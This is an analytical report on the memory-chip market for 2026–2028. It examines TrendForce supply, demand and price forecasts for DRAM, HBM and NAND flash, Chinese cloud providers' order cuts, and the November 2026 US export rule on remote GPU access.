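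Some makers made room for DRAM by producing less NAND flash. TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers* (2025) reports that Samsung was doing this, and that SK hynix was converting part of its site in Cheongju to HBM while building a new plant, M15X. Micron planned to get more DRAM from its factory in Taichung, Taiwan. In 2026, makers also switched their lines between products less often, because each switch takes up production time.

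A new building takes much longer to increase output. After construction, the maker has to install machines, which have long delivery times, and prepare materials. It then runs test wafers until enough of the chips work. Even on a finished line, processing a wafer takes roughly three months, and the chips must then be tested and packaged. TrendForce therefore expects the plants that open in 2027 to increase production meaningfully only in the second half of that year and to add substantial output only in 2028. It later warned of a growing risk that prices would fall in 2028.

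The Chinese maker CXMT is also expanding. It may add up to 30% to its capacity in 2027 and is selling more server memory abroad, according to DIGITIMES's *長鑫擴大伺服器記憶體出海版圖 2027年產能擴充上看3成* (December 3, 2026). If CXMT made a tenth of the world's DRAM (a round number for illustration), this expansion would add up to 3% to world supply, more than the whole gap TrendForce estimated for 2026. But DIGITIMES says server demand is growing much faster than DRAM supply.

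### How much wafer capacity HBM uses

HBM slows the growth of supply because each bit takes up more of a wafer than in other DRAM. In June, TrendForce published HBM's shares of wafers and bits. The last row, calculated from those shares, is HBM's wafers per bit divided by that of all other DRAM.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
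| Wafer use per bit, relative to other DRAM | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The result is lower than some figures in the press. In December 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed reports that a gigabyte of HBM uses four times the capacity of standard DRAM. At that ratio, HBM would take about 28% of wafers in 2026, compared with TrendForce's own estimate of 22%.

The use is higher mainly because HBM chips are larger, partly to make room for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and because more of them fail. I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge*, a TrendForce release from 2024, put the wafer area at 60% more than for other DRAM and the yield, the share of chips that work, at 50–60%. If we assume that 90% of ordinary DRAM chips work, these numbers give a ratio of 2.6 (1.6 × 0.90 / 0.55), close to the 2.5 for 2025. TrendForce expects HBM chips to be even larger in 2027.

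Raising HBM's share of wafers from 22% to 30% would reduce the average number of bits per wafer by about 6%, but makers can still increase output of other DRAM. If total bit supply grows by 24% in 2027, as TrendForce forecast in July, and HBM takes 13% of that supply, the supply of conventional DRAM grows by 19%.

The 30% may be too high. If total supply grows 24% and HBM's share rises from 9% to 13%, HBM output would grow by about 80%. By August 4, TrendForce was forecasting that HBM shipments would grow only 50–60%, which would put HBM at about 27% of wafers.

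Makers also had little financial reason to favor HBM. TrendForce estimated that, from the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM earned less than a wafer of chips for 64 GB server modules. Because HBM uses 2.9 times as much wafer per gigabit as DDR5, it would have to sell for about $8.70 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer as DDR5 did at its September contract price of $3.00. EconoTimes reported 2027 prices for HBM4 of at most $5.50 per gigabit. At $5.50, HBM4 would earn only about as much per wafer as DRAM sold at $1.90 per gigabit, the average Counterpoint calculated for all DRAM.

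Makers may accept the lower revenue to keep Nvidia and other large customers. TrendForce said in June that makers would divide their wafers between HBM and conventional DRAM based on the outcome of the HBM price talks. A wafer yields almost three times as many bits of conventional DRAM as of HBM, so if low HBM prices led makers to move wafers back to conventional DRAM, the shortage there would ease.

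### How fast demand has to grow

TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026), the summary of a paid report from July 28, forecasts 24% growth in bit supply for 2027 and attributes it to new factories and newer processes. For 2026, the hardware blog Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* attributes a growth figure in the mid-teens to TrendForce. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the limits on cleanroom space. On these figures, supply will grow faster in 2027 than in 2026, so the shortage will continue only if demand also grows faster.

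| TrendForce's forecasts | 2026 | 2027 | Date of the 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in DRAM bit supply | mid-teens | 24% | July 28, 2026 |
| Growth in server shipments | 17% | more than 17% | July 30, 2026 |
| Sufficiency ratio | -1% to -2% | further below zero | July 30, 2026 |
| Growth in HBM shipments | – | 50–60% | August 4, 2026 |
| Growth in server DRAM and HBM supply | – | 27% | August 25, 2026 |

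The July 30 outlook describes growth in bit demand for 2027 as robust but gives no figure. Demand must grow by more than 24% for the gap to widen.

HBM and RDIMMs make up 51% of supply in 2026. If demand for all other DRAM stays flat, demand for these two has to grow by 47% to raise total DRAM demand by 24%. With growth of 60%, HBM adds about 5 of those 24 percentage points, so RDIMM demand has to grow by 44% to add the rest. If server shipments grow by 20%, the average server needs 20% more RDIMM memory than in 2026.

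That is possible. AI servers hold much more memory than ordinary ones, so the average memory per server rises if they make up more of shipments. Demand for other DRAM might also grow, because this category includes the LPDDR5X in Nvidia's AI racks, and demand for those chips could make up for weak phone sales. But the increase is large, and it doesn't follow from server shipments alone.

Supply growth of 24% also means more DRAM for other buyers. Supply for servers grows by 27% and the rest by 21%, in a year when TrendForce expects fewer phones and laptops. Some of that 21% increase may be LPDDR5X for servers.

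Some orders are for stock rather than immediate use. TrendForce's *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (2026) reports that DRAM buyers were expanding "defensive stockpiling" and that this widened the gap between supply and demand. If all buyers increased their stocks from four weeks of use to six over a year, for example, their orders would exceed their use by almost 4%, about twice TrendForce's figure for the 2026 gap. The extra orders stop once the stocks are full, and buyers who then feel safe may order less than they use for a while.

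Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity expands and demand shifts (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). TrendForce forecast the opposite in July, although both firms expect more supply.

### Smaller memory configurations and Rubin Ultra

Buyers are also adapting by putting less memory in each system. The most prominent example is Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's AI processor for 2027. In June, TrendForce expected it to have 384 GB of HBM per GPU, in twelve-chip stacks of HBM4e. Since the third quarter, Nvidia has been considering three alternatives: eight-chip stacks of HBM4e, and twelve-chip or eight-chip stacks of the older HBM4. It had not decided by August 4, when TrendForce published *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026).

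The release gives two reasons for the review: the general DRAM shortage limits the wafers makers can assign to HBM, and it is uncertain when twelve-chip HBM4e will pass Nvidia's tests and how many stacks will work. Nvidia's first priority is speed. HBM4e would transfer 14–16 gigabits per second on each connection, while an improved HBM4 would reach only 11–12, slightly more than the current Rubin. TrendForce therefore expects Nvidia would save memory by using fewer chips per stack.

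Using eight chips instead of twelve would reduce the 384 GB to 256 GB, so the HBM for 100 GPUs would be enough for 150. If HBM limits Nvidia's sales, the company can use the saved memory to build more GPUs, and its HBM orders stay the same. At the NVL72's ratio, the 50 additional GPUs would need 25 more CPUs, each with its own DRAM, so the saving would increase total demand for memory.

If electricity, chip packaging or customers' budgets limit the number of GPUs, the smaller stacks reduce demand. Budgets could well become the limit, because TrendForce expects HBM prices to rise steeply in 2027. Several cloud providers are also considering using less HBM in their own AI chips.

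Efforts to use less of other types of DRAM are further along. In the first half of 2026, cloud providers and server makers reduced the RDIMM capacity of their servers. Nvidia later halved the memory on the CPU side of its Vera Rubin modules because it expected LPDDR5X to stay scarce through 2027. Halving the memory per CPU cancels the extra memory demand from going from one CPU per four GPUs to one per two, which is half of the increase that TrendForce's CPU argument describes.

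Savings like these are evidence of a shortage, since Nvidia would hardly have halved a specification if memory were plentiful, but they also reduce the shortage. Operators whose agents run slowly with less memory will go back to the larger configurations once they can get them, so the savings will only postpone their demand. If operators find that the smaller configurations work nearly as well, that demand will not return. In August, TrendForce even mentioned AI chips with a model's architecture built into the silicon as a way to reduce memory costs.

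TrendForce recognizes the risk to its forecast and lists the capacity of server modules as a "potential demand variable" in the contents of its July 28 report. In the calculation above, if RDIMM memory per server stays at its 2026 level and the other assumptions hold, demand grows by about 14% in 2027 while supply grows by 24%. The small shortage of 2026 would become a surplus of roughly 7%.

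## How Chinese cloud providers' cuts changed the 2027 forecast

Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud providers cut their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM. Around the middle of the quarter, Chinese providers also cut their planned purchases of enterprise SSDs. On November 25, TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts for both kinds of memory. It still expects DRAM to be scarce all year, but it now expects a surplus of NAND flash and falling prices.

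### What the providers cut, and why

The DRAM cut applies only to orders outside long-term agreements, according to TechPowerUp's *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, which reprints TrendForce's release. A buyer with such an agreement has often committed to a volume and can freely cut only its planned purchases beyond that volume. For example, if a provider gets 60% of its DRAM under agreements and drops a third of the rest, its total purchases fall by about 13%. North American cloud providers quickly took the DRAM that became available.

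The SSD cut was larger than the additional orders from North America. TrendForce gives no amounts and does not name the Chinese companies.

The November 25 release attributes the SSD cut only to the providers' worries about the supply of AI processors (GPUs). TrendForce had given more reasons in its NAND forecast about a week earlier. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) lists GPU shortages, high inventories and fierce competition over the price AI companies charge per token. 권 adds that Chinese providers have been slow to earn money from AI.

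How long the cuts last depends on which reason matters most. A provider without processors will order SSDs again once the processors arrive, and one with a full warehouse will do so once it has used up its stock. A provider that earns too little from AI may not order more until SSDs are cheaper. TrendForce doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed.

### Why fewer processors mean less memory

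Cloud providers buy most of their memory for particular servers. An AI server needs GPUs, HBM beside them, DRAM for its CPUs and SSDs to store data. If the GPUs don't arrive, a provider has little use for the rest. It can put some of the DRAM and SSDs into ordinary servers, but only if it planned to build more of those.

Memory stocks make the effect on orders larger. In a hypothetical example, a provider plans to build 1,000 AI servers next year, then learns that it will get GPUs for only 600. How much it cuts its memory orders depends on how much memory it already has in stock.

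| Memory in stock, enough for | Orders before, enough for | Orders after, enough for | Cut in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 servers | 1,000 servers | 600 servers | 40% |
| 200 servers | 800 servers | 400 servers | 50% |
| 500 servers | 500 servers | 100 servers | 80% |

Chinese providers had too few GPUs and high memory inventories, so their memory orders may have fallen much more than their plans for new servers. If so, part of the cut is temporary, because a provider that has used up its stock has to order memory for every server it builds.

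A GPU shortage in China doesn't necessarily reduce worldwide demand for memory. If another company buys the GPUs that Chinese providers can't get, it needs DRAM and SSDs for them. Worldwide demand falls if makers produce fewer GPUs in total, if the new owners install less memory per GPU, or if the Chinese providers use memory they had already bought instead of ordering more.

U.S. and Chinese government restrictions limit the supply of GPUs in China. American companies already needed a license to sell advanced AI processors to Chinese firms. Evertiq reports that China also restricts GPU purchases from abroad, and that the depth of the NAND downturn depends partly on whether those restrictions change.

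### The US rules of November 2026

On November 15 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, announced further restrictions in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They are meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. Chinese companies that could not import advanced GPUs could still use them over the internet in data centers outside China.

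The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has three parts that matter for memory demand:

- Data centers: Exporters need a license to ship advanced AI processors to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. The bureau decides on applications case by case.
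- Five more countries: Exporters need a license to ship these processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.
- Foundries: A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. When foundries and chip packagers export advanced logic chips, US rules presume that these are restricted data center processors unless certain conditions are met. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI processors.

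The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a processor's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that work together as one system count as one. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its processors.

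The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they may face export restrictions. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This leaves Chinese internet companies a large legal use for foreign data centers. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19 and may still change the terms. On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

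The data center part of the rule covers processors and the computers that contain them. It exempts HBM as a separate product and doesn't cover ordinary DRAM modules or SSDs, so it can reduce demand for memory only by preventing companies from building servers.

The rule can't have directly caused the DRAM cut, which began weeks before the rule was announced. The SSD cut came at about the same time as the rule, but TrendForce had already included it in a forecast that Evertiq reported on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Some providers may have acted early, since Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had generally expected parts of the rule. The older restrictions and the providers' inventories are probably better explanations for the cuts.

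The rule could still reduce orders in 2027. When a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, the owner of the data center buys the memory. An owner that loses Chinese customers may find others and keep its servers in use, but if it doesn't, it will probably build less. The foundry restrictions are more likely to reduce demand, because a Chinese-designed processor that no foundry makes needs no HBM or server DRAM. However, the foundry may use the freed capacity to make AI processors for someone else.

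TrendForce said on November 27 that both restrictions might slow the growth of DRAM demand in Asia, as the Japanese technology site すまほん (2026) reported in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* TrendForce's pessimistic scenario for DRAM prices includes even stricter American export rules.

### Why buyers took the DRAM but not the SSDs

A canceled order doesn't reduce a maker's sales when the product is scarce, because the next customer in line buys the goods, but it leaves the maker with unsold goods when supply and demand are nearly balanced.

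| | DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 100 |
| Orders before the cuts | 106 | 101 |
| Chinese cuts | -5 | -5 |
| New North American orders | +3 | +3 |
| Orders after the cuts | 104 | 99 |

The Chinese cuts can slow DRAM price increases even though DRAM makers still sell everything, because unfilled orders fall from 6 to 4 and buyers have less reason to outbid each other. NAND makers have one unit left over and may lower their prices to sell it.

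In July, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) estimated a 2026 supply deficit of 4–5% for NAND flash and 1–2% for DRAM, so NAND started out at least as scarce. Supply growth doesn't explain much of the difference either. TrendForce expects NAND output, measured in bits, to grow by 25–30% in 2027, and in July it forecast 24% for DRAM.

Given the deficits of 2026, demand has to grow in 2027 by roughly 19–25% for NAND and about 22% for DRAM to match supply. TrendForce expects a NAND surplus and a DRAM shortage, so it must expect NAND demand to grow by less than this and DRAM demand by more. The NAND and DRAM forecasts therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about demand.

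Weak sales of consumer devices explain only part of that. Phones and notebooks accounted for nearly 40% of NAND demand in July, and TrendForce expected production of both to shrink in 2027, though more slowly than in 2026. TechPowerUp reports that by November, device makers had used up the memory they bought before prices rose. They now pay current prices, so TrendForce expects them to raise device prices and put less storage in each device. But consumer devices also use a lot of DRAM. In TrendForce's August figures, 49% of DRAM supply goes to products other than HBM and standard server modules.

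Most of the difference must come from servers. According to Evertiq, North American providers have again raised their forecasts for 2027 because projects for AI agents and general-purpose servers are already under construction. This increases demand for both kinds of memory, but for SSDs the Chinese cuts outweigh the increase. In July, servers accounted for just over 40% of NAND demand in bits. TrendForce's estimate that data centers will take more than half of NAND flash in 2027 would be a clear increase if it also counts bits.

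IT之家, covering the same release, reports that total NAND demand will decline, while the English text mentions only pressure on demand growth. If demand shrank while output grew by at least 25%, supply would exceed demand by 19% or more. Revenue could then hardly grow by the 29% that TrendForce forecasts, so the English version is more plausible.

### How NAND makers get so many more bits

TrendForce expects NAND makers to raise capital spending by 26.7% in 2027, to $29.9 billion, which implies $23.6 billion in 2026. Spending in both years is only about 7% of the industry's revenue, a small amount for a 25–30% increase in output. Part of the extra output comes from getting more bits out of each wafer.

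Makers can stack memory cells in more layers, which adds bits without using more of the wafer's surface. They can also make more four-bit QLC flash in place of three-bit TLC. Raising QLC's share of cells from 20% to 40% (invented shares) would increase the average by 6%, from 3.2 to 3.4 bits per cell. Extra layers and new production lines would then have to provide another 18–22%.

In July, TrendForce expected Korean, American and Japanese makers mostly to upgrade existing lines, because they had little space and gave priority to DRAM. It expected Chinese makers to add the most new capacity. One of them, YMTC, has recently become more flexible in price negotiations, according to 권. YMTC ranks third in the world by bits shipped, so it can pressure other makers' prices.

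NAND makers might respond to a surplus by postponing upgrades. Those that also make DRAM could convert more NAND lines to DRAM, as Samsung and SK hynix already have, but this takes months, reduces output in the meantime, and would later add to the supply of DRAM.

### The price path for NAND flash

TrendForce expects contract prices for NAND flash to start falling in the first quarter of 2027. It had also lowered its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026.

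| | Forecast in early October | Forecast in mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | up 15–20% | up 8–13% |
| First quarter of 2027 | – | flat to down 5% |
| From the second quarter of 2027 | – | falling for all product categories, possibly faster as the year goes on |

On July 30, TrendForce expected the shortage to ease only in the second half of 2027, when new capacity and weak consumer demand would put downward pressure on prices. It added that wider use of AI agents might absorb the extra supply. By November, it expected prices to start falling about two quarters earlier.

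Spot prices support the new forecast. They had fallen more than 20% by the time of Evertiq's report, as distributors tried to clear stock. The price of a 512-gigabit wafer chip then fell another 3.2% between two DRAMeXchange counts, the later on November 23. These falls are much larger than the one-day declines of less than 1% in DRAM spot prices. But the largest cloud providers buy their SSDs under contract, and long-term agreements already cover about half of the industry's 2027 capacity.

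Even with these declines, NAND flash would remain expensive. If contract prices fell by 2.5% in the first quarter and 5% in each of the next three, they would end 2027 about 16% below their late-2026 level. Enterprise SSDs would then cost nearly four times as much as in mid-2025, based on the increases TrendForce forecast in August. If prices instead fell by 10% a quarter from the second quarter on, they would end the year 29% lower, and enterprise SSDs would still cost a little over three times as much as in mid-2025.

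According to Evertiq, the downturn will also depend on how quickly Chinese providers use up their inventories and on American policy after the midterm elections. Some large AI data centers planned for 2028 still need approval. If they are delayed, their owners will need fewer SSDs, and the surplus could last longer.

### What the new revenue forecasts imply

TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 come with growth rates, which make it possible to calculate revenue for 2026.

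| | 2026 (implied) | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $682 billion | $1,153 billion | 69% |
| NAND flash | $325 billion | $419.3 billion | 29% |
| Both | $1,007 billion | $1,572 billion | 56% |

DRAM accounts for $471 billion of the $565 billion increase, or 83%. Growth of 56% would be exceptional in most years, but it is a sharp slowdown from 2026, when revenue from the two kinds of memory grew about 4.5-fold by TrendForce's figures.

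DRAM's 69% revenue growth comes from more bits and higher prices. In November, TrendForce described supply as growing but gave no new rate. If supply grows by 24%, as TrendForce forecast in July, the average price rises by 36% (1.69 / 1.24). If supply grows by roughly 20%, as TrendForce's quarterly price forecasts imply, the average price rises by 41%.

Much of the 36–41% increase is already in current prices, because it compares the average price for 2027 with the average for 2026, which includes the cheaper months at the start of the year. The midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly forecasts put the average price in 2027 about 14% above the price in the last quarter of 2026. If prices stayed flat after that quarter, DRAM revenue would still grow by about 48% in 2027 (1.69 / 1.14), to roughly $1.01 trillion.

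In the 2027 forecast, NAND revenue and output grow at about the same rate, so the average price hardly changes from 2026. Contract prices can fall throughout 2027 and still average about the same as in 2026 because they start the year so high.

Quarterly revenue gives a similar result. TrendForce forecasts that NAND revenue will average $105 billion a quarter in 2027. The five largest NAND makers had revenue of $86.25 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming they account for 90% of the industry, total revenue was about $96 billion, and the price increase forecast for the fourth quarter would raise it to about $106 billion even if makers sold no more bits. Revenue in 2027 would then stay at about its late-2026 level, even though makers would produce many more bits.

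### How large the cut was

TrendForce did not publish its previous forecasts alongside the lowered ones. 金融界 reports only that both figures were reduced. The most recent earlier total in TrendForce's free releases is from May, when it forecast more than $1.28 trillion for 2027. The November total is 23% higher. According to EMSNow, the May forecast for NAND flash alone was $379.4 billion, also below the November figure. TrendForce must have raised both forecasts after May and then reversed part of the increase.

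The price forecasts can be used to roughly estimate the NAND cut. Lowering the forecast price increase for the fourth quarter of 2026 from 15–20% to 8–13% reduces the starting price level for 2027 by about 6%. If the previous revenue forecast was based on the higher range, this change alone removes about $27 billion from it. The earlier start of the decline and the lost SSD orders would make the full cut larger.

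In November, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the DRAM cut comes from later quarters. If it had previously expected prices to rise by 5–10% in every quarter of 2027, for instance, its November 18 forecasts would lower expected revenue for the year by about 5%, or $60 billion. North American providers took the DRAM that Chinese providers gave up, so nearly all of the cut should come from lower prices rather than fewer bits sold.

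## What a price plateau in 2027 and a fall in 2028 would mean

In TrendForce's base case, DRAM contract prices may plateau in the second half of 2027 before falling in 2028. During a plateau, prices stay high and hardly change from one quarter to the next, so a company that buys memory every quarter would still pay prices that include all the increases of 2025 and 2026.

### Smaller increases, falling prices and the end of a shortage

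GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that a computer maker can pay more at each renewal even as increases get smaller. Comparisons with the previous year can hide a plateau or even a fall. If prices follow the middle of TrendForce's forecast, at the end of 2027 they will be only 2.5% higher than in the previous quarter but 19% higher than a year earlier. If they then fall 5% in the first quarter of 2028, they will still be 5% higher than in the first quarter of 2027.

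Price increases can also get smaller while a shortage continues. In July, 장 (2026) reported in *메모리 가격 급등세 한풀 꺾일까* that memory was still scarce but prices had reached about the limit of what customers could bear. Han reported that by October price growth had slowed sharply, even though the shortage was getting worse because makers were restricting shipments.

Prices may even fall before the shortage ends. Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to fall short of demand by 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *内存市场将何去何从* (2026). Yet the bank expects Samsung's and SK hynix's DRAM prices to drop by about 20% in 2028. That is possible if buyers who paid extra for fear of running out stop paying it once the gap is small.

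### The price path through 2027

At its Seoul event on November 18, TrendForce gave a range for each quarter. The last three columns of the table apply the low end, the middle and the high end of every range, starting from a price of 100 in the fourth quarter of 2026.

| | Forecast change | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 105 | 108 | 110 |
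| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 108 | 113 | 119 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 108 | 116 | 125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 108 | 119 | 131 |

Prices would end 2027 between 8% and 31% above their level in late 2026. They would be 19–51% above their level in the third quarter of 2026, the last quarter before the forecast begins.

Only the low column shows a true plateau. In the high column, prices rise by another 10% in the second half of 2027. Both are consistent with TrendForce's November 27 statement, which said only that prices may go flat.

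The quarterly percentages come from EconoTimes, which reported on the event. TrendForce's releases of November 25 and 27 support the pattern of increases that shrink every quarter and may stop in the second half of 2027, but the accounts of those releases by 권 and 第一财经 give no quarterly percentages for that year. The 10–15% for the fourth quarter of 2026 matches TrendForce's forecast for conventional DRAM contract prices. The exact ranges for later quarters are less certain than the overall pattern.

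EconoTimes calls the figures average selling prices. These averages include sales under older agreements, so they usually move more slowly than newly negotiated contract prices. If TrendForce meant average selling prices in the strict sense, new contract prices could level off or start to fall while the average is still rising.

The price path also excludes HBM, whose price should rise steeply in 2027, so the average price of all DRAM should rise faster than this path.

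Spot prices are consistent with a plateau around the middle of 2027. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $48 in September. If it rises along the middle path, it will reach $54 in the fourth quarter, $58 in the first quarter of 2027 and $61 in the second, which is about what the chip cost on the spot market in late November. If spot prices stay there, buyers will have little reason to accept higher contract prices after the spring.

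### Why the average for 2027 is still much higher

A plateau late in 2027 would barely reduce what companies pay for DRAM over the whole year, because memory was much cheaper in early 2026. An index of server DDR5 prices shows the effect.

In August, TrendForce expected these prices to rise by about 270% in 2026. It forecast increases of 13–18% for server DRAM in the third quarter, according to DRAMeXchange, and 10–15% for conventional DRAM in the fourth. The midpoints of these ranges compound to a 30% increase in the second half, which leaves about 185% for the first half. The index is based on the assumption that prices rose by the same percentage in each of the first two quarters.

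| | Change | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | – | 27 |
| Q1 2026 | +69% (assumed) | 46 |
| Q2 2026 | +69% (assumed) | 77 |
| Q3 2026 | +15.5% | 89 |
| Q4 2026 | +12.5% | 100 |
| Average for 2026 | | 78 |

On the middle path, the average for 2027 is 114, 46% higher than in 2026. On the low path, where prices stop rising after the second quarter, it is still 38% higher. Even if prices stopped rising after December 2026, a company that buys the same amount of DRAM every quarter would pay 28% more in 2027 than in 2026.

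These results depend somewhat on how much prices rose in the first half of 2026. If they rose by 122% in the first quarter and 28% in the second, the average for 2026 was 81, and the increase on the middle path is 40%.

The same effect works in reverse in 2028. If prices fall from the first quarter on, the average price for 2028 drops less than the price does between January and December, because the year starts near the peak.

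### The base case

In the base case, contract prices for all DRAM products start falling in the first quarter of 2028. すまほん, which gives the fullest account of the reasoning, lists three assumptions: strong growth in bit supply from 2026 to 2028, slower growth in server shipments in 2028, and device makers with little ability to absorb further price increases.

The supply assumption is fairly safe, because makers are already building the plants. If construction runs late or makers shift wafers to HBM, prices would probably still fall, but a quarter or two later. But supply growth alone doesn't lower prices. In 2026 supply also grew, and prices rose because demand grew faster.

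Good evidence supports the assumption about device makers. As early as July, customers in the PC and phone markets were reaching their "affordability limit", according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). A laptop with 16 GB of memory needs eight 16-gigabit chips. At contract prices, these cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. If the chip price rises along the middle path, they will cost about $515 at the end of 2027. Few laptop makers can pass on an increase of more than $400 from the October 2025 level without losing sales.

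However, weak demand from device makers explains why price increases get smaller, but not why prices would fall. Phone and PC shipments fell in 2026, but DRAM prices still rose because cloud providers bought the chips instead. Weak demand from device makers can lower prices only if cloud providers stop making up for it.

The base case therefore depends most on slower growth in server shipments. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that servers take half of all DRAM bits in 2027, supply grows by 25% in 2028 and all other buyers take the same amount as before. Servers would then have to take 50% more DRAM to use up the new supply. If server shipments grew by 20%, each server would need 25% more memory. If shipments grew by 10%, each would need 36% more, so DRAM prices could fall in 2028 even if server makers had a record year.

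A recovery in phones and PCs would help only a little. Even if demand for DRAM outside servers rose 10%, server demand would still have to rise 40%.

TrendForce expects prices to fall in 2028 if server growth slows that year, as it currently forecasts. すまほん gives no growth rate for 2028, so outsiders can't check how far growth has to slow. Some slowdown is likely after two very strong years. A shortage of CPUs held up server assembly in the second quarter of 2026, and DRAMeXchange expects CPU supply to improve through 2027. Some servers delayed in 2026 will therefore ship in 2027, which raises growth that year and makes it harder to match in 2028.

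AI agents could keep demand for memory growing. TechInsights describes a move toward one CPU for each GPU, twice the ratio in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. If that change is still under way in 2028, memory per GPU will rise even if GPU sales slow.

第一财经's *壹评级：AI资本开支具备韧性，断言DRAM价格全面转跌为时尚早* (2026) disputes the forecast. It argues that North American cloud providers have given no sign of reducing their AI spending for 2027, and that restrictions on data centers abroad may lead China to build more at home. These are reasonable objections to a fall in 2027, but they are weaker against the base case, which assumes strong demand throughout 2027 and a slowdown only in 2028. TrendForce's forecast also doesn't require cloud providers to cut their spending. It has capital expenditure growing 50% in 2027, so growth of 20% in 2028 would be a marked slowdown.

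According to the same article, newer production processes lower the cost of each bit, so memory gets cheaper in the long run even when demand is healthy. A fall of a few percent in 2028 could come from lower costs and competition, but a fall of 10% or more in a single quarter would more likely mean that buyers have cut their orders.

### The bear case

In the pessimistic scenario, server makers react to lower demand forecasts by ordering less, and companies throughout the supply chain reduce their inventories. Neoclouds cut their investment or merge, and the US tightens its export rules further. Growth in server shipments then slows as early as 2027. Contract prices for conventional DRAM start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

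The fall starts only one quarter earlier than in the base case. The main difference is that it becomes steeper, in large part because of inventories. A server maker that uses the same amount of memory every week and keeps six weeks' worth in stock buys 13 weeks' worth in a quarter. If it cuts its stock to four weeks' worth, it buys 11 weeks' worth that quarter, or 15% less, while building the same number of servers. If many companies do this at once, a market that was short of memory by 1% or 2% has a large surplus for a few months.

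A price plateau could by itself lead to a fall, because buyers have inventories they can reduce and would have less reason to buy early. DRAM stocks at American cloud providers grew in the second quarter of 2026, when there weren't enough CPUs to finish servers, and TrendForce described customers' purchases that summer as "defensive". Some SSD buyers restocked in the spring because they expected higher prices and feared that servers would take all the available capacity, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. If memory will cost no more in six months than it does now, buying early ties up money without saving any.

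すまほん reports that buyers of consumer DRAM on the spot market already prefer to use up their stock instead of buying more. Two Taiwanese makers, Nanya and Winbond, are supplying some of the consumer DRAM that the largest makers no longer produce. But the shortage is worse elsewhere in the market, and server makers may behave differently.

Something similar happened in the fourth quarter of 2024, when PC makers started to reduce their stocks faster as device sales were weak and prices were turning down. TrendForce forecast that prices would fall by 8–13% for conventional DRAM and 5–10% for server DRAM in the first quarter of 2025, as reported in I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board*. The weakness was brief, and conventional DRAM contract prices rose by 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce.

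Long-term agreements could dampen a fall in prices, as TechInsights suggests, or make it more uneven. If half of all DRAM is under agreements that fix both volume and price, a 5% drop in total demand means a 10% drop in demand for the other half. Contract prices for that half would fall further, while the average selling price across all DRAM would fall less. If the agreements fix only volumes, they protect makers' sales volumes but not their prices.

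The accounts of the release don't give the size of the fall in either scenario. The table shows two invented examples using the same index as before. In the milder one, prices follow the middle path through 2027 and then fall by 5% a quarter. In the steeper one, they fall by 5% in the fourth quarter of 2027 and by 10% in each quarter of 2028.

| | Milder fall | Steeper fall |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 100 | 100 |
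| Q4 2027 | 119 | 110 |
| Q4 2028 | 97 | 72 |
| Average for 2028, compared with 2027 | -8% | -24% |

In the milder example, the price ends the two years almost back where it was in late 2026. In the steeper one, server DRAM ends 2028 slightly below its level in the second quarter of 2026, which is still about 2.7 times its price at the end of 2025.

### American politics and Nvidia's support for neoclouds

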